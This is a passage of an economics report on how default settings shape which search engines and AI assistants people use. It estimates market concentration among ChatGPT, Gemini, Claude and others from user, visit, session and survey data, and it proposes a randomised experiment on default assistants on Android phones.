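Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Bing by default, seems to show that defaults do affect which search engine people use. Mehta found that Bing had about 80% of searches on Edge and Google about 20%, the reverse of their positions on Windows computers as a whole. He accepted that some Edge users might be loyal to Microsoft, but did not think loyalty could explain such a high share.

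Yet the 80% is a poor measure of the default's effect, because many people who prefer Google have already left Edge for Chrome. Those who remain mind Bing least, and few Bing users in the field experiment switched to Google when they had to choose. We therefore can't use Edge to estimate how many Safari users would accept Bing.

In 2020 Google projected internally that it would lose 60 to 80% of its searches on iPhones and iPads if another search engine replaced it as the default in Apple's Safari browser. The opinion puts the corresponding loss in net revenue at $28.2 billion to $32.7 billion, which helps explain why Google paid Apple roughly $20 billion in 2021.

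Google's estimate is higher than the field experiment would suggest. When Allcott and colleagues simulated Bing as the default on every desktop browser, Google lost about 44% of its searches. The difference may be that people can find it harder to change a setting on a phone's small screen. But Google's figure is also a forecast of something that never happened, and a company deciding how much to pay for a default has reason to consider bad outcomes. Still, Google made the estimate for its own use, not to persuade a court, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals are only a click away.

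The largest measured effect is in the Internet Explorer figures that Chen and Schwartz's *The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* recounts. As the table above shows, the rise was 70 points at internet providers with the default and 10 points at those without it, a difference of 60 points. The two groups started at the same level, which makes the comparison more convincing, but the providers chose whether to accept Microsoft's terms. Those that accepted may also have promoted the browser in other ways or had less experienced customers.

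### Why some effects are so much larger than others

It matters a great deal whether the default moves to a rival or merely disappears. In Hovenkamp's model, Google's advantage over a rival is

Δ = *V*₁ − *V*₂ + (δ₁ − δ₂)σ

where *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the quality of Google's technology and the rival's, and σ is the switching cost. (The δs here have nothing to do with patience: δ₁ is 1 if Google is the default, δ₂ is 1 if the rival is, and otherwise they are 0.) When Google is the default, its advantage is the difference in quality plus σ. A choice screen takes away σ. Making the rival the default takes away 2σ, because people now have to make an effort to get back to Google.

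In the earlier example with strong learning (η = 0.8), Google would lose 12.5% of all users with a choice screen and 25% with a rival as the default. The gap is probably much wider in practice, because Hovenkamp's model leaves out inattentive users, who stay with a new default but would mostly pick Google on a choice screen. In Allcott and colleagues' simulations, making Bing the default everywhere reduced Google's market share about 30 times as much as a choice screen on Chrome did.

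A choice screen helps rivals even less when the gap in quality is large. In Chen and Schwartz's model, everyone agrees which search engine is better, so everyone picks it from the choice screen. The weaker engine does better when the leader is the default, because being the default lets the leader show more ads, which drives some people away. Chen and Schwartz don't expect a result this extreme in practice, since tastes differ and people have imperfect information. But the model shows why a remedy that is good for users in the short run can leave a rival with too few users to improve.

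People also have to know the rival search engine. Russia differs most from the rest of Europe in this respect. The field experiment is consistent with this, since hardly anyone in it chose Bing until they had used it. So is the small effect of active choice in Omar Vásquez Duque's 2022 survey experiment. A survey can record which search engine people pick when asked, but not what they will be using a month later or whether they would change their minds after trying another.

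It is harder to tell how much the type of device matters. In its complaint against Google, the Justice Department argued that defaults are "especially sticky" on mobile devices, and said that Google had recognised this. Choice screens had little effect on European phones, and active choice had little effect on American desktops, so the device may matter less when people have to choose than when someone changes their default without asking. Most of the controlled experiments have been on desktops. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, 2026) describes the first academic experiment to change search defaults on phones, with a later phase to test whether people's new habits last.

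For AI assistants, the Russian case may be a better guide than the European one. The UK plans to list assistants on choice screens, which mostly help products that people already recognise. ChatGPT is at least as familiar as any assistant that comes preset on a phone, so a choice screen could take many users away from the preset one. Those users would probably go to ChatGPT, the market leader, and a small assistant few people have tried could do as badly as most of Google's rivals did in Europe.

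## How concentrated is the use of AI assistants?

The use of AI assistants is less concentrated than the use of search engines, but how much less depends on the measure. Google has 90% of searches, while ChatGPT has about 46% of the assistant market by monthly users and about 81% by how often people open each assistant.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to 0. Squaring gives big firms extra weight, so a market split 80–20 between two firms scores 6,800, while one split evenly scores 5,000.

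### Monthly users

ChatGPT's share of users fell below half for the first time in March 2026, according to Sensor Tower (2026), a firm that estimates the use of apps and websites. By May it was 46.4%, or more than 1.1 billion monthly users, as Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reported. Gemini had 27.7% (662 million) and Claude 10.3% (245 million). No other assistant had as much as 5%. For the three leaders, the index is

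46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026

The smaller assistants together add less than 80. The total is therefore just over 3,000, slightly less than the 3,333 for three equal firms. In search, Google's 90% share alone makes the total at least 8,100.

ChatGPT's 46.4% must be its share of all the assistants' user counts added together, not the percentage of assistant users who use ChatGPT. Dividing each assistant's user count by its share gives the same total every time, about 2.4 billion. Sensor Tower's *State of Web 2026* (2026) explains that the firm removes duplicates between one brand's app and its websites, so someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop counts once. But someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice in the total. If ten people all used ChatGPT and five of them also used Gemini, ChatGPT's share would be 67%, not 100%.

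Many people who use a smaller assistant also use a larger one. Salience, a marketing agency, reports Similarweb estimates that 86 million people use Claude and that 29 million of them, about a third, also use both ChatGPT and Gemini. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI team, found that people who visit other chatbot sites almost always visit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as well.

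Google's own figures for Gemini are much higher than Sensor Tower's. Google reported 950 million monthly users in July and more than 1 billion in August, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). Using 950 million raises Gemini's share to 36% and lowers ChatGPT's to 41%, but the index hardly changes, at about 3,060. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, which isn't directly comparable with Google's monthly count.

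### Web visits and the trend since 2025

The newest worldwide figures are shares of visits to the assistants' websites in October 2026. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses Similarweb's estimates, puts ChatGPT at 56.6%, Gemini at 24.7% and Claude at 11.7%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 3,970 worldwide and 4,460 in the US, where ChatGPT has 62.9% of visits.

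Visits are more concentrated than users because ChatGPT's users come back more often. In September, its average web visitor made 12 visits, while Gemini's and Claude's each made about 8.5. Counting visitors instead of visits lowers the index to about 3,400.

The table shows Momentic's shares at several dates, with the index calculated from all seven assistants it covers.

| Month | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Index |
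|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 76.5% | 5.6% | 1.4% | 6,040 |
| May 2025 | 79.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 6,350 |
| October 2025 | 73.1% | 14.0% | 2.3% | 5,580 |
| January 2026 | 64.5% | 23.3% | 2.3% | 4,740 |
| April 2026 | 54.7% | 27.4% | 8.2% | 3,840 |
| July 2026 | 55.3% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 3,920 |
| October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | 3,970 |

Google's share of search has barely changed since 2010, but ChatGPT's share fell by about 25 percentage points between August 2025 and May 2026. It has recovered slightly since then.

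ChatGPT's share fell because visits to Gemini more than doubled in the year to October 2026, helped by Google's other products, and visits to Claude grew more than sixfold. Visits to ChatGPT's website stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion a month from July 2025 to October 2026.

ChatGPT also lost share on American phones. Its share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Nolan's *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026). By April 2026 it had 38.1% of daily app users, according to *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from the app-tracking firm Apptopia. In August, Meta AI came second with 17.7%, ahead of Gemini with 17.2% and Claude with 14.4%. Apptopia warns that many people use Gemini outside its app. It also added Meta AI to its main US comparison only in July, so earlier and later shares are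 not comparable.

StatCounter, the source of the 90% figure for Google's share of search, also publishes shares for chatbots, but these may not reflect how much people use each one. StatCounter's figure for ChatGPT fell from 80% in September 2026 to 52% in October, while ChatGPT's share of visits fell by less than a percentage point. Momentic suspects that StatCounter measures how often assistants send people to other websites, which would favour assistants that give many links.

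The index doesn't show how far ahead the leader is. In Italy, Gemini had 44.8% of visits in September and ChatGPT had 43.5%. Yet Italy's index was about 3,960, almost the same as the worldwide index for October, when ChatGPT had more than twice as many visits as Gemini.

### How much people use each assistant

ChatGPT's lead is largest when measured by how often people open each assistant. It had more than 81% of the 76 billion sessions on six assistants in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). No rival reached 10%. By this measure, the concentration index is above 6,500, much closer to the index for search.

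Both Graphite and Momentic use Similarweb data, but Graphite adds app sessions to web visits. Together, their figures suggest that about 90% of ChatGPT's sessions take place in its apps, compared with about 70% for its rivals.

But app sessions and web visits are counted differently. A web visit continues until someone has been inactive for 30 minutes. Opening a website four times in 20 minutes therefore counts as one visit, while opening an app four times may count as four sessions, so the total probably exaggerates ChatGPT's lead. In Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, the company's chief executive, Ethan Smith, acknowledges that he couldn't independently check the app data. He also says he has a financial interest in arguing that AI is large and growing, since Graphite sells marketing services for search engines and AI assistants.

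Measuring by time spent gives a result between those for users and sessions. Huang (2026) reports in *State of AI 2026* that the average ChatGPT user spends about 215 minutes a month with it, compared with 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these averages by Sensor Tower's user counts gives ChatGPT 71% of the time spent on the three assistants, for an index of about 5,500. If users of the smaller assistants spend as long as Gemini's do, the index for the whole market is about 4,500. These figures are rough because the averages may not hold for both apps and websites. On US websites alone, ChatGPT had 53% of the time in March.

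The measure at the other extreme counts everyone who ever uses an assistant. In February 2026, 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and 6% Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Converting these percentages into shares of a total, as Sensor Tower does, gives a concentration index of only 2,300.

Researchers can also ask people about their primary assistant, the one they use for most tasks. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) found that ChatGPT was the primary assistant for 58% of US users in June 2026, Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%.

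| What one counts | Place and date | ChatGPT | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who ever uses it | US, February 2026 | 38% | 2,300 |
| Monthly users | World, May 2026 | 46% | 3,000 |
| Web visits | World, October 2026 | 57% | 4,000 |
| Primary assistant | US, June 2026 | 58% | 4,100 |
| Web and app sessions | World, September 2026 | 81% | Over 6,500 |
| *Google search, for comparison* | World, 2026 | – | At least 8,100 |

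The best measure depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know how many people a faulty assistant might reach should count users, but user counts understate how much people depend on ChatGPT.

### Zou's survey of American users

Zou works for Profound, which sells software for tracking how AI assistants mention brands. Businesses have more reason to buy it if they believe several assistants matter, so Profound has an interest in the survey's finding that smaller assistants have valuable niches.

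The survey covered 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou recruited them through Prolific, which also supplied participants for the Bing experiment. She weighted the answers by age and education to match the population of AI users rather than all adults, since young and educated people use AI more. For example, a group that makes up 20% of adults but is half as likely as average to use AI should count for 10% of the sample. The weighting made little difference to the main results. ChatGPT's share as primary assistant was 60% without weights and 58% with them, though it would have been 52% if Zou had weighted the sample to match all adults.

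| Assistant | Have heard of it | Used it in the past month | Primary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% |
| Grok | 68.5% | 19.9% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity | 46.8% | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek | 44.5% | 9.7% | 0.6% |

Almost as many people used Gemini as ChatGPT, but about two-thirds of ChatGPT's users made it their primary assistant, compared with a third of Gemini's and a fifth of Claude's. The margins of error are at most 2.3 percentage points.

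The percentages for use in the past month add up to 292%, so the average person had used almost three of these assistants. Dividing each percentage by that total gives an index of about 1,960, compared with 4,100 for the same people's primary assistants. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of measure affects the index, because differences in country, date or data collection can't explain the gap.

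#### Different assistants for different tasks

Zou asked people which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, including coding, looking up information and companionship. For coding, ChatGPT had a 39% share, Claude 33% and Gemini 15%. ChatGPT and Gemini both had larger shares for looking up information than for coding. Copilot's share was about twice as high for work as for personal tasks.

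For coding, the index is about 2,850, well below the 4,100 for primary assistants. Zou defines a person's primary assistant as the one that handles the majority of their tasks. This seems to mean kinds of task rather than hours, so a programmer who uses Claude all day but asks ChatGPT for recipes, travel tips and personal advice could count as a ChatGPT user.

Four in five people had tried a second assistant, but only 43% named different assistants for at least two kinds of task. Splitting tasks this way was most common among people whose primary assistant was Claude (51%) and least common among those whose primary assistant was Gemini (38%).

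Phone data suggest that fewer people multihome. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of American chatbot app users regularly used just one app, 11% used two and 3% used three or more, according to Apptopia. Apptopia counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. It left out websites, so someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Claude on a work computer would appear to use only one. Even so, the 14% who used more than one app is about twice the share who multihomed in the Bing experiment, though that study excluded many multihomers.

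Zou's sample probably includes unusually many people who like to try new tools. For every ten ChatGPT users, Zou found nine Gemini users and four Claude users, while Pew had found about five Gemini users and one Claude user. Claude grew quickly between the two surveys, which may explain much of its increase, but Gemini grew far too little to explain its own. Weighting by age and education can't correct for an interest in new software. The true multihoming rate may therefore be lower than 43%, and the smaller assistants' shares may be too high.

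#### Trust and knowledge

Zou also asked people to rank the companies by trust. Among those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. Claude also beat Gemini by 66% to 34%, and ChatGPT beat Gemini by 60% to 40%. Each comparison leaves out people who didn't rank both assistants, some of whom may have trusted one of them very little.

Only 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% of non-users and 78% of users. Zou concludes that the challengers have to earn trust through use, while ChatGPT and Gemini already benefit from their reputations.

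This would fit the Bing experiment, in which Google users had a higher opinion of Bing after trying it. But Zou surveyed people only once, and those who trust Claude may be more likely to start using it. Zou acknowledges that her data can't separate the two explanations. ChatGPT's users trust it about as much as Claude's users trust Claude (78% and 76%), so the larger gap for Claude comes mainly from lower trust among people who don't use it.

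Many people know little about how AI assistants handle their data. More than 80% were concerned about what happens to their conversations, but roughly 60% didn't know whether their assistant's maker used those conversations for training. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

Zou then compared how many of five protective measures people had taken, such as using temporary chats or deleting their history. People who knew their assistant's training policy had taken 0.34 more measures on average than otherwise similar people. An extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more. Zou concludes that people lack information more than concern. But taking protective measures could also lead people to learn the policy, because someone who opens the privacy settings to delete their history may read about it there.

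Zou estimated how much people value privacy by having each person make six choices, each between two imaginary plans with different prices and data rules. On average, people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. Because the choices were hypothetical, the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

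### Did the assistants grow at each other's expense?

The leading assistants mostly grew together through the end of 2025. Researchers at the University of Maryland, McGill University and the University of Southern California examined worldwide app use from May 2023 to December 2025 and found little evidence that one assistant's gains came from another's losses. Every major model launch they tracked coincided with growth across the whole market, according to *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026).

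By one estimate, ChatGPT had about 79% of the market, Gemini 12% and Claude less than 1%. According to the same source, OpenAI relies on its scale, Google on its other products and Anthropic on users who pay more. Claude earned over 40 times as much revenue per user as Gemini.

In a rapidly growing market, a launch on almost any date will coincide with growth, so the timing doesn't show that the launch caused it. A company can also lose potential users to a rival while its total number of users rises. The study therefore gives good evidence that the assistants could all grow at once, but weaker evidence that they weren't competing for the same people.

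The researchers warned that this might not last once growth slowed or investment became scarcer. More recent data suggest it may already be ending. Between May and October 2026, ChatGPT gained 483 million monthly web visits and Claude gained 301 million, but Gemini lost 266 million and the four smaller assistants in Momentic's data together lost about 200 million. Some of the lost visits may have moved to apps. But according to Apptopia, the number of Americans using chatbot apps each day, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, also fell in June, July and August.

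### What the counts miss

Most of these figures leave out AI answers inside other products. The largest omission is Google's AI Overviews, which appear on nearly four in ten US searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Counting AI Overviews users would make Google the largest provider, though many of them never chose to use an assistant.

The Next Web reports that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. Graphite estimated each company's share of search and assistant use combined by adding the questions people ask assistants to ordinary searches. It put Google's worldwide share, including Gemini, at 71% in late 2025 and ChatGPT's at 20%, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 5,400. The estimate assumes that people use every assistant for the same mix of tasks as ChatGPT, and it relies on app-session data that probably exaggerates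 ChatGPT's use.

Counts of web visits also leave out much of the use of Gemini on Android phones and in Google's office software, Copilot in Windows and Microsoft 365, and Meta AI in Meta's other apps. Momentic's worldwide figures exclude Doubao, Ernie and Qwen, three of the main Chinese-language assistants. DeepSeek gets 73% of Chinese visits to the seven assistants in the data, but domestic services outside that group are larger.

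Different assistants can use the same underlying models, so even a complete count of assistants would not show how many people depend on each model. Perplexity sends questions to models from other companies, and Copilot uses models from OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Copilot may still get answers from an OpenAI model.

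## Do people choose their assistant, or does the device choose for them?

ChatGPT became the most used assistant without being preset on any major phone or computer. OpenAI released it as a website in November 2022, and people had to find it themselves. By the time Apple first connected it to Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, in December 2024, it had 300 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

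Defaults therefore can't explain how ChatGPT took the lead. They may explain more of the growth of Gemini, which Google has put on Android phones and in its other products. The evidence suggests that a device strongly influences which assistant people try and which one they use for quick requests, but has less influence over which one becomes their primary assistant. That evidence comes from surveys and market data, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people a default assistant.

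ChatGPT may still benefit from inertia that no device maker created. A writer for the phone site PhoneArena uses it for most tasks "simply because I started with it first", and also because Gemini gave more false answers.

### What comes preset on phones

People use roughly 5 billion Android phones and iPhones, according to an estimate by the research firm Omdia cited in BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026). Google and Apple decide which assistant most of these phones open first.

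| Phone | Preset assistant | What the owner can change |
|---|---|---|
| Most Android phones | Gemini | Can pick another assistant app or none, but can't go back to Google Assistant |
| Samsung Galaxy | Gemini, with Bixby and Perplexity also on the S26 | Can change the default assistant and what the side button opens |
| iPhone | Siri | Can add ChatGPT to Siri, but can give the side button to a rival only in Japan |

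On Android, Google has gone beyond changing the default and begun removing the older Google Assistant, so users who prefer it can no longer keep it. *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Google emailed users in August 2026 to tell them the removal would start on 4 September. *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* (Simons, 2026) found that by the end of September the option to switch back had disappeared from three phones of different brands. Some users objected that the old assistant was more reliable for controlling their homes and could carry out some commands offline.

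Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* reproduces Google's notice to users that Gemini will now appear when someone says "Hey Google" or holds the power button. The same applies to watches, earbuds and car displays that work through the phone.

Phone owners can replace Gemini with another assistant app, or select "None", in the phone's default apps settings, according to Google's help pages. The setting is several menus deep and its name varies between manufacturers. Deleting the Gemini app, which is probably what most people would try first, doesn't remove Gemini as the default.

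Switching assistants takes another step on Samsung phones. Samsung tells owners in *Use Gemini or Google Assistant on your Galaxy phone* to hold the side button to open Gemini, but the button's action and the default assistant have separate settings, so someone who changes only one may not get the result they wanted. Changing both still takes only a few minutes, like changing a search engine, and the Bing experiment suggests that so little effort rarely stops people who are paying attention and want to switch.

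Samsung has also begun to put competing assistants on the same phone. In *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility*, it announced that people would be able to open Perplexity by saying "Hey Plex" or holding the side button. Android Authority reported that the Galaxy S26 comes with Perplexity, Gemini and Samsung's own assistant, Bixby, and that owners choose which they prefer in the settings. Separate wake words let people use several assistants without choosing between them, which a browser's search bar doesn't allow, although the side button still opens only one.

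Siri is the default assistant on iPhones. Apple released a much-improved version, Siri AI, with iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, according to AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026). It is still a test version, runs only on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models, and was not available in the EU at launch.

iPhone owners can install any assistant's app, and if their phone has an Action button, they can set it to open that app. But they can use the side button to open a rival voice assistant only if they are physically in Japan and have a Japanese Apple account, according to Apple's guidance for developers, *Launching your voice-based conversational app from the side button of iPhone*.

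### What did OpenAI get from being inside Siri?

OpenAI expected the 2024 deal that built ChatGPT into the iPhone to produce billions of dollars a year in subscriptions, but that "hasn't come close to happening", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Considering Legal Action Against Apple Over 'Strained' Siri Partnership* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Apple had reportedly described the opportunity as comparable to its deal with Google over search in Safari.

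The comparison was always weak because ChatGPT was not the default. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, dated December 2025, the feature is off until the owner turns it on. Even then, Siri receives the request first. With the older Siri, people could ask for ChatGPT by name, or Siri could offer to consult it when a request seemed suitable. They could also let Siri pass on such requests without asking each time.

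Siri AI has made ChatGPT harder to reach in one respect. People who use Siri AI must now ask for ChatGPT explicitly, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide* and OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*. They can no longer have Siri send requests to ChatGPT automatically. Apple added a way to switch to ChatGPT inside the new Siri app, but the app starts with Siri. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) describes the switching feature from a test version.

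An unnamed OpenAI executive blamed Apple for the disappointing results, telling Bloomberg that the company hadn't "even made an honest effort". OpenAI was considering legal action at the time, so it had reason to blame Apple. MacRumors also reports that users had to say "ChatGPT" to get an answer from it, which doesn't quite match Apple's description of the older Siri.

Even if OpenAI is right about the money, subscription revenue is a poor measure of how much people used ChatGPT through Siri. They can use it without an account, and Apple then forbids OpenAI to store their requests or train models on them, so someone could ask it a question every day without bringing OpenAI any payment or data. Google, by contrast, can earn advertising revenue from a Safari search immediately. Many of the iPhone owners most likely to pay for ChatGPT presumably also had its app already.

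The episode shows that an optional feature behind another company's default may be worth little. We can't infer from it what OpenAI would have gained if the side button had opened ChatGPT.

Other assistants may get a place in Siri like ChatGPT's. Pritchard (2026), in *WWDC 2026 was Apple's AI renaissance*, noted that Apple's June announcement left out a rumoured choice of other chatbots in Siri. But code in iOS 27 would allow Claude to appear in the same way as ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). Companies often leave code for unreleased features in their software, so Apple may not offer this option.

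### The agreement between Apple and Google

Google has a different role on the iPhone. In a joint statement, Google (2026) and Apple announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple will build its next generation of AI models, which help run Siri, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple said that, after careful evaluation, it had chosen Google's technology as the most capable foundation.

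This makes Google a supplier to the default assistant, but that assistant is still Siri, and someone who holds the side button may not know that Google is involved. In the Bing experiment, the most important effect of a default was that people got to know the preset product. Here that product is Siri, so a person who likes it has still learned nothing about the Gemini app.

Google may not gain much data either. The companies said Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple devices and Apple's Private Cloud Compute, and they didn't mention Google receiving people's requests.

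Campaigners against Google's default payments see the agreement as an extension of that practice. In a 2026 submission, *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services*, Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, cite it as evidence that Google's deals for "exclusive default status" now extend to assistants. But the joint statement contains nothing about exclusivity, and ChatGPT is still available in Siri.

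Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year for search, while Apple pays Google for Gemini. The price is $1 billion, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026). The group, which campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, argues that because Google pays Apple so much more than it receives, it is in effect subsidising Apple's use of Gemini. That is possible, but Google was paying Apple for search long before Gemini existed. The argument would be stronger with evidence that Google had raised those payments, or threatened to cut them, to win the Gemini contract.

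The agreement matters more for concentration among models than among assistants, because an iPhone owner who uses Siri and an Android owner who uses Gemini might both get answers from closely related models.

### How much of Gemini's growth comes from its position?

The American Economic Liberties Project has a stronger case on Android. It points out that Google pays Samsung "enormous sums" to make Gemini the default on Galaxy phones, and that Gemini's share of the chatbot market rose from 7% in December 2024 to nearly 30%. It concludes that Google is trying to dominate AI with the same method that protected its search monopoly.

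The payments suggest that Google values the position. But the cause of the rise in market share is unclear, because Gemini was improving at the same time. Google released a popular image editor in August 2025 and a much stronger model, Gemini 3, that November. Both gave people reasons to seek out Gemini regardless of which assistant their phone's power button opened.

Website visits offer a rough check on whether people choose Gemini without a phone default, because holding the power button opens an assistant on the phone, not Gemini's website. In Momentic's figures, Gemini's share of web visits rose by 9 percentage points between October 2025 and January 2026. Phone defaults can't have caused that rise directly. They may have helped indirectly, if people got to know Gemini on their phone and then opened it on a computer. Google can also send people to the website from its other products.

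Gemini's share of web visits did not rise after Google began removing the old assistant in September 2026, and it was lower in October than in July. We can infer little from this about the effect on phones, where any extra use would show up, but we see no sign that people who encountered Gemini on their phones went on to use its website.

A PhoneArena poll provides what looks like the strongest evidence that defaults influence people's choice of assistant. It asked readers for their go-to assistant on their Android device, and Gemini got 83% of the votes, while Claude and ChatGPT got about 6% each. The site's writer attributes Gemini's lead to the ease of saying "Hey Google".

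Readers chose whether to answer the poll, and they are clearly unusual. Claude narrowly beat ChatGPT among them, but in Zou's US survey, eight times as many people used ChatGPT as their primary assistant as used Claude. Gemini was the primary assistant of 25% of users in that survey. If about 40% of the survey's users have Android phones, Gemini can be the primary assistant of at most about 60% of American Android users, even if everyone who mainly uses Gemini has an Android phone.

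The two results may also measure different things. The PhoneArena writer prefers ChatGPT for most tasks but uses Gemini for quick, simple requests because it is easier to reach. Someone like this could truthfully name Gemini as their go-to assistant on the phone and ChatGPT as their primary assistant.

Google doesn't seem to publish how many Gemini requests begin at a preset access point and how many begin in its app or on its website, although these counts would help answer the question. Even the default setting on Android is ambiguous, because the option "Google" could mean either Google Assistant or Gemini before the old assistant's removal. Google's *Get started with the Gemini mobile app* explains that some phones came with Gemini as the primary assistant, while on others people downloaded it or accepted a prompt to switch.

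A simple equation shows why the missing count matters. Gemini's share of all requests, *G*, is

*G* = *a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

where *a* is the fraction of all requests to assistants that begin at a preset Gemini access point, *d* is Gemini's share of those requests, and *c* is its share of all the others. Suppose *G* is 30% and *d* is 90%. If a tenth of requests begin at the preset access point, Gemini must be winning 23% of the rest, so many people are choosing it. If three-tenths begin there, it is winning only 4% of the rest, and nearly all its use depends on the default. The overall share is the same in both cases.

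### Copilot and Meta AI

Being easy to reach has not been enough to make Microsoft's Copilot or Meta AI a leading assistant. Microsoft includes Copilot with Windows, and many new PCs have a Copilot key. Meta has put Meta AI into WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that the assistant had a billion monthly users. Yet Copilot is the primary assistant of only about 4% of US users, and Meta AI of fewer than 1%.

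Many people try the assistants built into products they already use, but few make them their primary assistant. In Zou's survey, only about one in eight of Copilot's users did so, and about one in 35 of Meta AI's. Claude has no comparable placement, and one in five of its users made it their primary assistant.

Copilot seems to be in a similar position to Bing on Windows. Almost everyone who uses AI already knows ChatGPT, so someone who finds Copilot on a new computer can usually compare the two.

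The placements also differ from a default search engine. When someone types a question into Safari's address bar, Google answers it without any further step, but people usually open WhatsApp to talk to a friend, and the assistant is there in case they have a question. Copilot is closer to a true default, but people who work on a computer often have a browser open already and can open ChatGPT from a bookmark.

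These cases show that wide placement isn't enough to make an assistant people's main one. It may still help, since Copilot and Meta AI might have even fewer users without it. Perplexity and DeepSeek are on far fewer devices, and they too are the main assistant for only about one in twenty of their users.

Meta AI may also be doing better than the survey suggests. Its separate app ranked second to ChatGPT's in Apptopia's count of daily US users, and Zou's respondents may differ from the people who use Meta's apps most. Some people may also open Meta AI every day but use other assistants for most tasks.

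Many companies buy Copilot along with Microsoft's office software, so the employer makes the choice rather than the person or the device. This may be why Copilot does better for work than for personal tasks.

### An experiment that would settle it

In September 2026, Google removed its old assistant from Android phones over several weeks, which could serve as a natural experiment. Researchers could compare the use of ChatGPT and Claude on affected phones with their use elsewhere, using the method that Decarolis and colleagues applied to search. If the new default drew people away from rivals, use of those apps should have fallen on Android.

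iPhones make a poor comparison group in most countries because Apple released its new Siri only ten days after Google began. The EU is an exception, since Siri AI wasn't available on iPhones there. Researchers could study Apple's change by comparing iPhone owners in Ireland, which is in the EU, with those in Britain, where people use the same language and many of the same apps. Both comparisons would need data on how often people use each assistant on each kind of phone. App-tracking firms have some of this data, but they may miss requests made by voice or by holding a button.

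A randomised experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could recruit Android users, install software that records which assistant each person uses and how they opened it, and observe them for two weeks before changing anything. They could then assign people at random to four groups:

| Group | What happens |
|---|---|
| Control | Gemini stays the default |
| Active choice | People must pick a default assistant from a list |
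| New default | Researchers make a rival the default and leave people alone |
| New default, then choice | Researchers make a rival the default for two weeks, then people must pick from the list |

The design follows the Bing experiment, and comparing the groups would separate the causes of inertia in the same way.

For assistants, though, the researchers should count requests separately by where they begin. If people with a new default asked it for timers and football scores but kept using ChatGPT for letters and spreadsheets, the default would affect little beyond quick requests. If they also started opening the new assistant's app on purpose and using it for longer tasks, the default would be shaping their choice of primary assistant.

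The experiment would have to include people who already use several assistants, whom the Bing study largely left out. It would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in the share who make the rival their primary assistant. It should follow participants for several months, since many people in the Bing experiment took weeks to switch back.

A rival assistant may not have access to all the phone functions Gemini can use, so people might abandon it for that reason and not because they prefer Gemini's answers. Researchers could reduce this problem by separately analysing requests that need those functions. They couldn't run the full experiment on iPhones outside Japan, because Apple lets people assign the side button to another assistant only in Japan.

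### The default model inside ChatGPT

There is better evidence about a smaller default, the model that answers when someone opens ChatGPT. Until August 2025 this was usually GPT-4o, which replied quickly. People could also select a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering and tends to do better on hard questions. On a given day, only 7% of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan and fewer than 1% of free users did so, according to figures Altman posted that month.

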